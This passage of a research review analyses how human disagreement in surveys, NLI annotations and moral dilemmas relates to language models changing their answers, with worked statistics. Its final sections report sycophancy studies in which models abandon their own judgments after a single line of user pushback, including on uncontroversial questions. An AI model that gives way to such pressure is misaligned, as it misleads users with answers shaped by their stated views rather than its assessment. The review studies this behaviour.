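where *P* is the expected vote share and Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* between people. If everyone is equally undecided, the variance is zero and the rate is 2*P*(1 − *P*). If everyone is certain, the variance is *P*(1 − *P*) and nobody changes. The vote share therefore sets only a ceiling on wavering. On an evenly split question, anywhere from 0% to 50% of people might change their answers, and on a 90–10 question, anywhere from 0% to 18%.

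Party preference shows that people can change their answers far less often than the ceiling allows. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans three ordinary two-option questions and repeated them about a week later. Depending on the question, 86.7% to 97.4% of answers stayed the same, compared with 79.5% for conjoint choices. Party preference was the most stable, at 97.4%, although Americans have long divided fairly evenly between the two parties. For questions like ValueGround's two-option items, a change rate of 3% to 13% is therefore a better guide than 23%, at least among Americans who answer online surveys.

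Unstable answers also affect the label. Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a true preference but reports the opposite with probability τ. Two reports then agree with probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ), so an agreement rate of 86.7% implies a τ of about 7%. The expected survey result is

reported share − 0.5 = (1 − 2τ) × (true share − 0.5).

Since τ is below 0.5, these mistakes move the share towards 50% but not past it. True support of 60% becomes 58.6%, and 52% becomes 51.7%. Sampling error can reverse the smaller lead more easily, so with 1,000 independent respondents, the chance of a reversed label at 52% true support rises from 10% to about 14%.

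If τ were the same for all two-option questions, their margins would shrink by the same proportion and keep their order. But confusing questions probably have a higher τ. With a τ of 20%, true support of 70% would appear as 62%, and the margin would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. A small margin can therefore result from a confusing question or a divided public.

The formula also assumes that both sides make mistakes equally often. Suppose 52% of people favour an option, but 10% of them report the opposite because the view is unpopular, while only 5% of the other side do. The reported share is 0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 49.2%, so the label is wrong. A larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong share. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem by itself, because the overall rate of agreement doesn't show which side is misreporting. The estimate of 2–3% reversed labels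 therefore covers sampling error only.

### Counting sides instead of averaging codes

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, summarised the same survey by calculating a "value polarity score" for each topic from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Survey data. The score is the weighted share of respondents who answered in the half of the scale that the researchers counted as support. They then asked models to imagine the answers of several random people, calculated the share in favour, and measured the rank correlation between the human and model scores across topics. Because the score doesn't depend on which option wins, a move from 51% to 49% barely changes it, whereas the same move would reverse the label in ValueGround.

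The distance of this share from 50% could replace the midpoint margin. In the table of invented answers, the country where everyone answers 6 would then go from nearly tied to unanimous. The country where 60% answer 5 would have a margin of 0.10 instead of 0.167, and its majority label would switch to the opposite end of the scale.

Shares can also mislead when a question has a neutral option. If 40% agree, 30% answer "neither" and 30% disagree, the 40% in favour looks like a majority against. Counting only the people who took a side gives 57% in favour, which avoids that mistake but hides the 30% who had no preference.

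Each measure suits a different version of the hypothesis. The midpoint margin is the right one for testing whether models miss ValueGround labels, or flip, where the label could easily have gone the other way, because those labels depend on the average. Dividing the margin by its standard error would be better still, since a margin of 0.02 is less secure on a two-option question than on a typical ten-point one. The share of respondents on each side is more suitable for testing whether models are unreliable where people take opposing sides. The modest link that Wang and colleagues found is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that arbitrary labels are the main cause of flips than against the idea that divided opinion is.

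Neither the midpoint margin nor the share of answers on each side can distinguish a polarised public from an indifferent one. A country split evenly between 5 and 6 and a country split evenly between 1 and 10 both have a margin of zero and 50% of answers on each side. Their standard deviations differ, at 0.06 and 0.50 on the rescaled scale. Testing whether models waver where individual people waver would require asking the same people twice, which a single wave of the survey does not do. The other measures need only the published survey answers, so anyone with ValueGround's saved model outputs could test them on the same 2,865 pairs without rerunning a model.

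## ChaosNLI: one hundred human judgments on each sentence pair

ValueGround's margins come from averaged survey codes, which can hide how people's answers were split. Research on natural language inference offers a more direct measure, because people and models read the same short texts and choose between the same labels. In this task, a reader sees one sentence and decides whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the first sentence is "A guitarist is playing in a band", then "Some people are performing" is an entailment, "Nobody is making music" is a contradiction, and "The guitarist is famous" is neutral.

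Two standard test sets for the task, SNLI and MNLI, have five human labels for each sentence pair and treat the majority label as the correct answer. If 60% of readers favour one label and 40% another, a majority of five randomly chosen readers will pick the less popular label 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for 100 readers. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) therefore collected 100 new judgments on each of 4,645 items for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, and named the resulting dataset ChaosNLI.

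ChaosNLI includes 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, all pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The other 1,532 items are the development set of αNLI, a two-option task in which readers see the beginning and end of a story and pick the more plausible middle. In one example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a mess. A burglar is a more plausible explanation than a husband who came home and closed the window.

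Careless votes would look like real disagreement, so Nie and colleagues screened their annotators. Each had to label five easy examples correctly before starting, and 39.9% of those who attempted the SNLI and MNLI test failed. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on these lost access to the task.

The new majority label differed from the old one on 10.6% of the αNLI items, 25.0% of the SNLI items and 31.8% of the MNLI items. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second states that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators thought the second sentence followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

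Some of the disagreement arises because the texts don't make clear whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined 500 items each from the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI and found this ambiguity in nearly half. Readers who assume that the sentences refer to the same thing and readers who don't can choose different labels without either group making a mistake.

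### Entropy with three labels

With three labels, the distance from 50% no longer describes how votes are spread, so Nie and colleagues used entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of annotators who chose label *i*. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. For the headphones item, with 93 votes for neutral and 7 for entailment,

*H* = −0.93 log₂ 0.93 − 0.07 log₂ 0.07 ≈ 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 bits.

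In another SNLI pair, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Annotators split 50–50 between entailment and neutral, so the entropy is exactly 1 bit. The table also includes some invented splits for comparison.

| Votes for the three labels | Share of the leading label | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 |
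| 93, 7, 0 | 93% | 0.37 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 60% | 1.37 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 34% | 1.58 |

A 60–20–20 split has higher entropy than a 50–50 tie, even though its leading label has three times as many votes as either rival. High-entropy items are therefore not always nearly split, and a bin of them can contain both arbitrary and secure labels. This problem does not arise on αNLI, which has only two options, so entropy always falls as the margin widens.

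### Accuracy by level of agreement in 2020

Nie and colleagues tested nine models that predate today's chatbots: the base and large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, plus BART, ALBERT and DistilBERT. They trained the models on more than 900,000 labelled pairs from SNLI and MNLI, and separately on about 170,000 αNLI examples. They then divided the ChaosNLI items by entropy into bins of roughly equal size, pooling SNLI with MNLI and keeping αNLI separate.

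Models' accuracy against the new majority label fell from about 90% in the bins where people agreed most to about 50% in the bins where they agreed least. Most models scored below 60% there. A model that always gave a test set's most common label would score 50.5% on αNLI, 53.7% on SNLI and 46.3% on MNLI. These baselines are for whole test sets, so they are only a rough guide to any one bin, but some models did no better than chance on the most divided items.

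A randomly chosen annotator's accuracy would fall similarly, from 93% on the headphones item to 50% on the parachute item. Nie and colleagues concluded that a model's prediction on low-agreement items is little more than a random guess at the majority opinion, and questioned whether improving scores on those items is useful.

But their own data suggest that many of these labels were predictable. They recruited 100 new annotators for each of 200 random items per test set. The majority of this new group matched the existing label on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The best models scored 85%, 79% and 64%, respectively. On MNLI, then, labels that a new group would overturn could explain at most about 14 percentage points of the 36% error rate. The remaining errors must have another cause, such as difficulty that people and models share or a failure specific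 to the models.

### The same pattern in newer models

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found the same link between human agreement and accuracy in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models as in the 2020 models. They also read 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. For one item, 31 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen the same answer as the model.

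Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. All nine missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 were in the third of items with the highest entropy in the human labels, 10 were in the middle third and 5 were in the lowest. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the models' answer.

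Only 28 of Kohli's 3,000 items had two labels tied for first place, and switching the label on all of them changed the accuracy of the models' majority vote by at most 0.7 percentage points. A bias shared by the models mattered more. In about half of the 51 unanimous errors, the models chose contradiction where people preferred another label, although contradiction was the majority label on only 16.5% of the items. So human disagreement and a fault in the models can affect the same items.

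### Reordering the options for 32 judges

A language-model judge is a model that rates or labels text in place of a person. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Is a Judge Panel Worth?*, gave ChaosNLI items to 32 such judges from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers sampled 1,000 items from each test set, about equally from those with low, middle and high entropy in the human labels. The models answered in one word at temperature 0, which makes a model produce its most probable output.

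On average, the judges matched the human majority on 66.0% of the MNLI items, 81.2% of the SNLI items and 90.6% of the αNLI items. The MNLI figure is only slightly higher than the 64% scored by the best 2020 model, which was trained on that task. The instructions may explain some of the remaining disagreement, because the prompt used the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", whereas the human annotators had decided whether a statement was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.

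Li and colleagues then changed the order of the label names in the prompt, or swapped the two αNLI hypotheses. They compared answers from 31 judges on 489 MNLI items and 492 SNLI items, and from 29 judges on 492 αNLI items. Answers changed 1,524 times on MNLI and 1,127 times on SNLI. Those are about 10% of the MNLI answers and 7% of the SNLI answers if the counts cover one reordering, or half those rates if they combine the two reorderings the study collected. Li and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between repeated calls.

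The share of flips that began as wrong answers was 1.62 times the overall error rate on MNLI, 2.81 times on SNLI and 5.36 times on αNLI. Most of the size of these ratios follows from simple arithmetic rather than from flips clustering on difficult items.

| Change | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 701 | 549 |
| Wrong to right | 699 | 525 |
| Wrong to a different wrong label | 124 | 53 |

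Gains and losses nearly cancelled, so accuracy hardly moved. When accuracy doesn't change, at least half of all flips must start from a wrong answer, however rare wrong answers are. On αNLI, about 9.4% of answers were wrong, so dividing a one-half share of flips by the share of wrong answers gives a ratio of 0.5/0.094, or 5.3. Any set of flips that left accuracy unchanged would produce a similar ratio, whether or not people disagreed about the items. Wrong answers were still less stable than right ones. They were about 2.3 times as likely to flip on MNLI and about 4.7 times as likely on SNLI.

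### Where flipped answers go

The destinations of the flips are more informative. When a judge abandons one of three labels, two remain, and a random choice would land on the more popular one half the time. Li and colleagues found that 87.4% of flips on MNLI and 91.7% on SNLI went to the remaining label with the most human votes. (On αNLI, only one other option remains, so the comparison is impossible.)

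They caution that when an answer began wrong, the best-supported remaining label is the majority label, which is also the correct one. A judge that favors popular labels and a judge that corrects its mistakes would both switch to that label, so we cannot use these flips to tell the two apart.

Flips away from the majority label avoid this problem. Every other label is wrong, so correctness can't explain which one the judge chooses. The label with the second-most human votes received 90.3% of these flips on MNLI and 92.5% on SNLI.

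This doesn't require a judge to have data on how people voted. On the parachute item, nobody chose contradiction, so a judge that could rule out an absurd answer would move between entailment and neutral, as people did. Neutral also lies between the other two labels, so a slightly stricter reading would change entailment to neutral before contradiction. Either way, the judges mostly switch between readings that people also find plausible, which fits the idea that some items are hard for both judges and people.

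The order of the options still had some effect of its own. On αNLI, 22 of the 29 judges flipped more often toward the hypothesis listed first, and the median judge did so in 61.5% of its flips.

Li and colleagues also simulated judges that changed their labels as often as the real ones, but on randomly chosen items. In 86 of 91 comparisons, a real judge's departures from the human votes stayed more similar to the other judges' than the simulation predicted. So whether a judge changes its label seems to depend partly on the item. Zhang and colleagues found little such similarity between models when they added invented words to exam questions, perhaps because distractions affect each model differently, while an ambiguous sentence is ambiguous for all of them.

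### Why the gradient may be steeper than ValueGround's

In ValueGround, Wang and colleagues found that flips became only modestly rarer as the human margin widened. This contrasts with ChaosNLI partly because the results measure different outcomes. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in ChaosNLI concerns label disagreement, not flips. The flip results from the 32 judges show what the answers changed to, but don't give a flip rate for each level of human entropy.

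Putting both results on the same scale also narrows the contrast. If accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in equal steps across five bins, the correlation between bin and correctness for single answers would be about 0.31 in magnitude, roughly three times ValueGround's 0.108.

Several features of ChaosNLI could explain the remaining difference, though no experiment has isolated them. ChaosNLI measures entropy directly from people's votes for the labels that the models choose between. ValueGround's margin can be narrow even where people broadly agree. If that is common, it would make any real link between divided opinion and flips look weaker.

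The number of judgments is a weaker explanation. One hundred votes measure how divided people are on an item far more reliably than the original five did, which probably made the ChaosNLI gradient easier to see. But ValueGround's margins rest on much larger samples, so they should contain less sampling error than ChaosNLI's vote shares. Any advantage for ChaosNLI would have to come from the quality of its judgments. Its annotators passed repeated checks and judged the exact text the models later read.

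The kind of task may matter most. Readers disagree about the parachute sentence because the text is ambiguous, and a model faces the same ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with one another more on political texts that trained human coders disagree about, possibly for a similar reason. But when a country divides over whether having children is a duty towards society, the question may be clear and people may hold firm but opposite values. A model asked for that country's typical view has to recall a fact about its population, and the wording of the question doesn't show how evenly people were split.

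Researchers could test this last explanation by asking the same judges which label most readers would choose, instead of asking for their own reading. If the gradient became much flatter, the difference between judging a text and predicting a population would be a likely reason for ValueGround's weaker link. If the gradient stayed as steep, the way each study measures human division would deserve more attention.

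## Moral dilemmas and contested value questions

Two people can fully understand a moral dilemma and still disagree about it, so dilemmas resemble ValueGround's questions more closely than ChaosNLI's ambiguous sentences do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger et al., 2025) compares the verdicts of people and models on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

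Other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason. Russo and colleagues kept the replies that either blamed or cleared the person who posted, and recoded them as "unacceptable" or "acceptable". Models were probably trained on many Reddit threads, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post in neutral language. They then dropped every post that GPT-4o-mini still identified as coming from the forum, which left 7.2% of the 22,451 posts. The remaining dilemmas have 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 each.

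A dilemma's consensus score is the vote share of its leading verdict, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Ten models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged each dilemma as many times as the commenters had. Russo and colleagues then calculated

gap = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable"|.

The average gap between models and people was 0.23 for o1, 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and up to 0.34 for the other models. A mixed panel, which drew its answers from all ten models in turn, had a gap of 0.22. The gap was small where human consensus was above 0.9 and grew as consensus fell. Near an even split, it was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixed panel. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

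The gap is a distance between two distributions, not a rate of label disagreement. Each model's repeated answers show how split the model is, which is a competing predictor of flips, but Russo and colleagues did not measure flips.

### Why the gap grows near an even split

A model that always gives the majority verdict never disagrees with the label, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin disagrees half the time.

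| Consensus | Gap if the model always follows the majority | Gap if the model tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both averages equal GPT-4o-mini's, so we can tell almost nothing from an average gap of 0.25 about how many labels a model missed. The majority-following model never misses a label, yet it also reproduces the main finding that the gap widens as consensus falls. Near an even split, the gap hardly depends on whether the model matches the label. On a 55–45 dilemma, for example, a model that always gives one verdict has a gap of 0.45 if that verdict is the label and 0.55 if it isn't.

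The real models did not always give the majority verdict. In the lowest consensus group, the GPT models' gap was 0.34, smaller than the 0.45 for a model that always did, so their answers must have varied somewhat. If their overall average was 0.25, their gap in the other four groups averaged about 0.23, compared with 0.20 for a model that always followed the majority. That would mean they backed the majority verdict less often than the commenters did on some fairly clear dilemmas. This calculation assumes that consensus averages 0.55, 0.65 and so on in the five groups. Russo and colleagues describe the groups as equal ranges of consensus, but each contains 323 or 324 dilemmas, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the ranges were equal. They may have divided the dilemmas into equal fifths instead.

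Another of their experiments suggests that most of the gap on contested dilemmas arose because the model's answers varied too little. Before each answer, they gave the model a different set of values to consider, sampled from the reasons commenters gave on similar topics. For the dilemmas with the least consensus, the gap fell from 31 percentage points to 5. That is surprisingly small, because even a perfect imitator giving 32 answers to an evenly split dilemma would miss the human share by about 7 points on average.

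On another Reddit forum, r/relationship_advice, the gap between people and models widened as consensus rose. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared advice from four small or inexpensive models with the forum's top-voted comments. The gap in how often people and models used language about leaving the relationship was 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments used it, and 0.34 on posts where at least 80% did. Part of this increase comes from the selection, because choosing posts where more people say "leave" raises the human rate and widens the gap even if a model is equally cautious on every post. The study measured the wording of advice, so it can't give a rate of label disagreement. Still, divided opinion can't explain the models' caution on posts where at least 80% of comments agree.

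### What a thread's verdicts represent

Survey researchers ask the same questions of everyone in a sample drawn from a defined population. Reddit commenters choose which threads to answer, so the people judging a wedding dispute may differ from those judging a quarrel over rent. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the forum over-represents people who are online, expressive and comfortable discussing personal matters in public. The commenters also read the original posts, while the models received GPT-4o-mini's versions, which may have lost details that swayed people. A majority verdict on the forum therefore represents the views of that thread's commenters rather than those of a country's population.

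Small threads also make opinion look less divided than it is. If a crowd is evenly split, 32 verdicts will produce an average consensus score of 0.57. If the true split is 55–45, the minority side will win about 23% of the time, far more often than in a survey of 1,000 people.

Commenters can also read earlier verdicts before writing their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how such information affects people. Their 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole twice. Between the two judgments, they saw information about the forum's verdicts or, in the control group, chose a topic label for the dilemma. People changed their verdict or became less confident in it for 5.3% of judgments in the control group and 15.9% after seeing how the forum had split. Among those who saw the split, the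 rate was 27.3% for people in the minority and 7.9% for people in the majority.

These rates suggest that visible verdicts inflate consensus, though probably not by much. In a crowd that privately splits 60–40, the majority would lose 4.7 percentage points and gain 10.9, ending at about 66%, even if every weakened judgment were a changed verdict. Forum users see individual comments instead of exact percentages, so the effect on them could be weaker. It could also be stronger if people who see they are in the minority don't comment at all.

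Counting upvotes rather than comments would probably exaggerate consensus further. Chen and colleagues counted comments partly because votes tend to concentrate on the leading verdict. Van Nuenen argues that voting on r/relationship_advice also favours certainty and blunt instructions, and hides ambivalence.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how certain commenters sounded, which vote shares don't measure. When the minority made up less than about 30% of commenters, the majority usually sounded more certain. Near an even split, either side could sound more certain. Researchers could give models the same 135 dilemmas and test whether the models' answers flip more where commenters disagree or where commenters sound uncertain.

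### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices that earlier studies had put to people, in which two patients need a transplant but only one kidney is available. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

In one experiment, the patients in 14 scenarios differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. On average, 17.3% of human answers went to the less popular patient. The figures for models ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The model figures mostly reflect how often a model departed from its own usual choice, so a model could score close to zero while always choosing the patient whom most people rejected.

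Another experiment measured label disagreement directly, using scenarios from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). In the clear scenarios, one patient was better on every attribute, and typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, as did the models. In the contested scenarios, each patient was better in some respects, people were divided, and most models often preferred the patient most people had not chosen.

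This supports the idea that models miss labels mainly on near-split items. But the contested scenarios both divided people more than the clear ones and required weighing one consideration against another, and either difference could explain the misses. Trade-offs alone don't make models' choices inconsistent, however. When the choice was between a 90-year-old who didn't drink and a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day, all nine models chose the younger patient every time.

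The models also differed from people in consistent ways. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. They often chose against patients with a history of serious crime, even when those patients had child dependants or drank less. A model whose priorities differ slightly from the public's will usually agree with the public when one patient is far ahead, but may choose the other patient when the two are close. Disagreement in close cases can therefore reflect a consistent difference in values, even if the model never guesses at random.

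### Indecision in people and models

People can be unsure of their own answers to these choices, as well as disagree with each other. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) presented the same six kidney scenarios repeatedly, within and across five sessions. The scenarios had different numbers of trade-offs to vary their expected difficulty. People's answers were more stable on two of the scenarios than on the other four. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), some participants changed their minds as they explained their reasoning about whether a patient's dependants or working hours mattered. Others wanted more information before deciding.

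Dickerson and colleagues let models express indecision by adding a third option, flipping a coin. The human answers came from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). People chose the coin flip in most scenarios, while models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

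Training on human choices made models express indecision, by flipping a coin, more often, but usually in cases where the person had not. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on the same people's remaining decisions. In more than 60% of the cases where the models flipped a coin, the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

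Individual people thus waver on kidney allocation, but most of these models seldom vary their answers when the prompt stays the same. The models' departures from the majority in contested cases look more like stable wrong answers than human hesitation.

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models still preferred the same patient after the prompt was changed in one of three ways: removing the record of earlier answers, shuffling the scenarios, or describing Patient B first. Averaged over the nine models, each change flipped between 10% and 15% of preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro never flipped. Gemini 2.0 Flash flipped on 43% of the scenarios after shuffling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped on 36% both when the record was removed and when Patient B came first.

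Almost all the flips occurred in the seven scenarios where the patients had different numbers of dependants. Models also disagreed with people, and with one another, about how much dependants should count. The flips therefore depended on the content of the question, but Dickerson and colleagues did not compare flip rates with human vote shares. With only 14 scenarios, such a comparison could not show whether the flips were related to nearly split human opinion or to some other feature of questions about dependants.

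### Topics that GPT-4 called controversial

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. Chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. GPT-4o was about 17% more consistent on the uncontroversial topics, and Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent. Some readers take this older study as evidence that models change their answers more where the public is divided.

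Those two figures compare answers to different questions on the same topic, so they are not flip rates. For example, one question is whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and another is whether people could misuse it if it were legal. Someone can sensibly answer "yes" to both, but the scoring counts the first "yes" as support for euthanasia and the second as opposition.

This scoring could by itself create part of the gap. In the American questions, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that answered "yes" to everything would look consistent on national parks and inconsistent on euthanasia. The other countries' questions had a similar imbalance.

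Moore and colleagues also compared answers to paraphrases of a single question, which is closer to measuring flips and avoids the problem with "yes". Chat models were again generally more consistent on uncontroversial topics. But the measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, so a shift from 90% to 60% "yes" counts as inconsistency even though the preferred answer hasn't changed. The measure is zero when the probabilities stay the same and about 0.46 when they reverse completely.

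Moore and colleagues also defined their "controversial" class without using vote shares. They asked GPT-4 to list controversial and uncontroversial topics in four countries, then asked human annotators how controversial the resulting questions were. The annotators considered 77% of the controversial sets controversial, but also 46% of the uncontroversial ones. One of the controversial topics for the United States is women's rights, which includes a question about equal pay for equal work. Few people would openly disagree on that question, and Llama 3 was almost perfectly consistent on women's rights. The study can show that models are less consistent on topics reputed to be controversial, but not that their answers change more often as opinion approaches an even split.

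One of its findings also casts doubt on a proposed link between divided opinion and flipping. If models waver because their training text argues both sides, base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chat assistants, should already waver more on divided topics. Yet Llama 3's base version was about equally consistent across topics, while the chat version was far less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights. The later training may therefore have created much of the difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because a base model that gave every question similar, middling probabilities would also look consistent.

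## The model's own uncertainty as a rival predictor

A model's answers to a question can vary more or less from run to run than people's answers vary from person to person. On kidney allocation, for instance, most models gave the same answer almost every time to choices on which people wavered. A model's departures from the survey-based labels might therefore depend on its own uncertainty and have little to do with how divided the public is.

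### Measuring a model's own split

If a share *p* of a model's repeated answers to a question are "yes", one convenient measure of its split is

*u* = 1 − |2*p* − 1|,

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they divide evenly. With three or more options, researchers usually use entropy instead. A small number of repeats gives only a rough estimate. Even after 21 identical answers, the chance of a different answer next time could plausibly be as high as 13%.

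The repeats must also be separate from the answers used to count flips. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time to every question in a benchmark, whether the question uses words or pictures. A researcher asks each question three times in words and once in pictures, and records a flip when the picture answer differs from the first written answer. The true flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 32%, on every question. The table shows what the researcher finds after sorting the questions by whether the three written answers agree.

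| Three written answers | Flip rate if they include the first answer | Flip rate if they are three further answers |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 21% | 32% |
| Not all agree | 44% | 32% |

In the middle column, uncertainty seems to double the flip rate, although the model is equally uncertain about every question. When the first answer is a stray "no", the three answers usually don't all agree, and the picture answer has an 80% chance of differing from the first. Leaving the first answer out of the uncertainty estimate removes this false pattern.

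Separate repeats don't fully solve the problem, because the model's answers to uncertain questions flip more often even when nothing in the prompt has changed. To show that a new format or a user's objection has more effect on those questions, a study has to subtract these background flips.

### More flips near a model's own even split

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted them with a test protocol called SycoLens. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user. They gave eleven models 240 short first-person accounts, asked whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable, and drew 21 answers per account to estimate each model's own split. They then showed the model one of its own majority answers, added a line of pushback from the user and asked for a final answer. A matched control repeated the exchange without the pushback, so that

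effect of pushback = flip rate with the line − flip rate without it.

One line opposed the model's answer by saying "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable"). An account counted as near a model's own boundary if at least 4 of the model's 21 answers were in the minority, so the group includes some fairly lopsided splits. Across ten of the models, the line's effect was 39.7 percentage points larger on these accounts than on accounts where all 21 answers agreed (95% interval 34.8 to 44.8). For a milder objection, "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was 36.5 points.

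GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose more under the stated opinion (38.1 points) than under the objection (4.7), while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose more under the objection (21.7) than under the stated opinion (13.1). The gap appeared under both lines, so it probably doesn't depend on one kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang chose their main tests after a first look at the data, but the intervals are so far from zero that this choice is unlikely to matter much.

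An even split doesn't guarantee a flip, though. Neither line had a detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, even near its boundary. On an arithmetic task, the stated opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate near its boundary by only about 4 points, compared with 65 on the moral accounts.

Rewriting a question, without any pushback, produces a similar but looser pattern. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Some versions changed a trivial detail, some changed the narrator's point of view, and some added a persuasive line, such as a claim that the narrator's friends approved. Four models from 2024 and 2025 then chose among five verdicts, including blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither.

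For a random 200 dilemmas, they ran the original text 15 times. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, which avoids the double counting in the invented example. The correlation between a model's entropy and its flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. (Their abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the split-sample figures are the safer ones.)

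Entropy is scaled so that an even spread over all five verdicts scores 1. Fitted flip rates rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4, which is roughly the entropy of 14 runs split 9 to 5 between two verdicts.

A model's uncertainty predicts whether it will change its answer on factual questions too. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled six open models 100 times on each of 3,185 ten-option questions from medicine, economics and business, and GPT-5.4 50 times on a subset. They then asked a four-option version of each question, suggested a new wrong option and recorded whether the model switched to it.

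| Questions | Switch rate when all sampled answers agreed | Switch rate when they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

These are averages over seven very different models. On economics, Llama 3.3 switched on 7.0% of the questions it had answered consistently and 77.2% of the others. On business, Olmo 3.1 switched slightly less often when its answers had varied. Guo and colleagues did not run a control without a suggestion, so part of each gap may come from answers that would have changed anyway.

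A model's wording can also suggest that it will later change its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models were more likely to give way to counterarguments when their first answer was long or heavily hedged. In simulated discussions between models, *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found that opinions with higher entropy later shifted by more variable amounts.

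### Flips on questions a model always answered the same way

A large gap between uncertain and settled questions doesn't mean that most flips come from the uncertain ones. Each group's contribution to the total effect is

contribution = share of questions × average effect in the group.

The stated opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 91.7 points near the model's boundary, but only ten accounts fell there. The rise was 17.5 points on accounts where all 21 answers had agreed, but there were enough of these to produce 60% of the total effect. That share was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the other two of the three models that the opinion moved most.

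In one of these settled accounts, the narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 draws and again in the control. But after the user claimed to be fairly confident that it was wrong, Sonnet 5 called it wrong. Huang and Zhang did not measure how much people disagree about the accounts, but the public is unlikely to be split over cleaning a wound.

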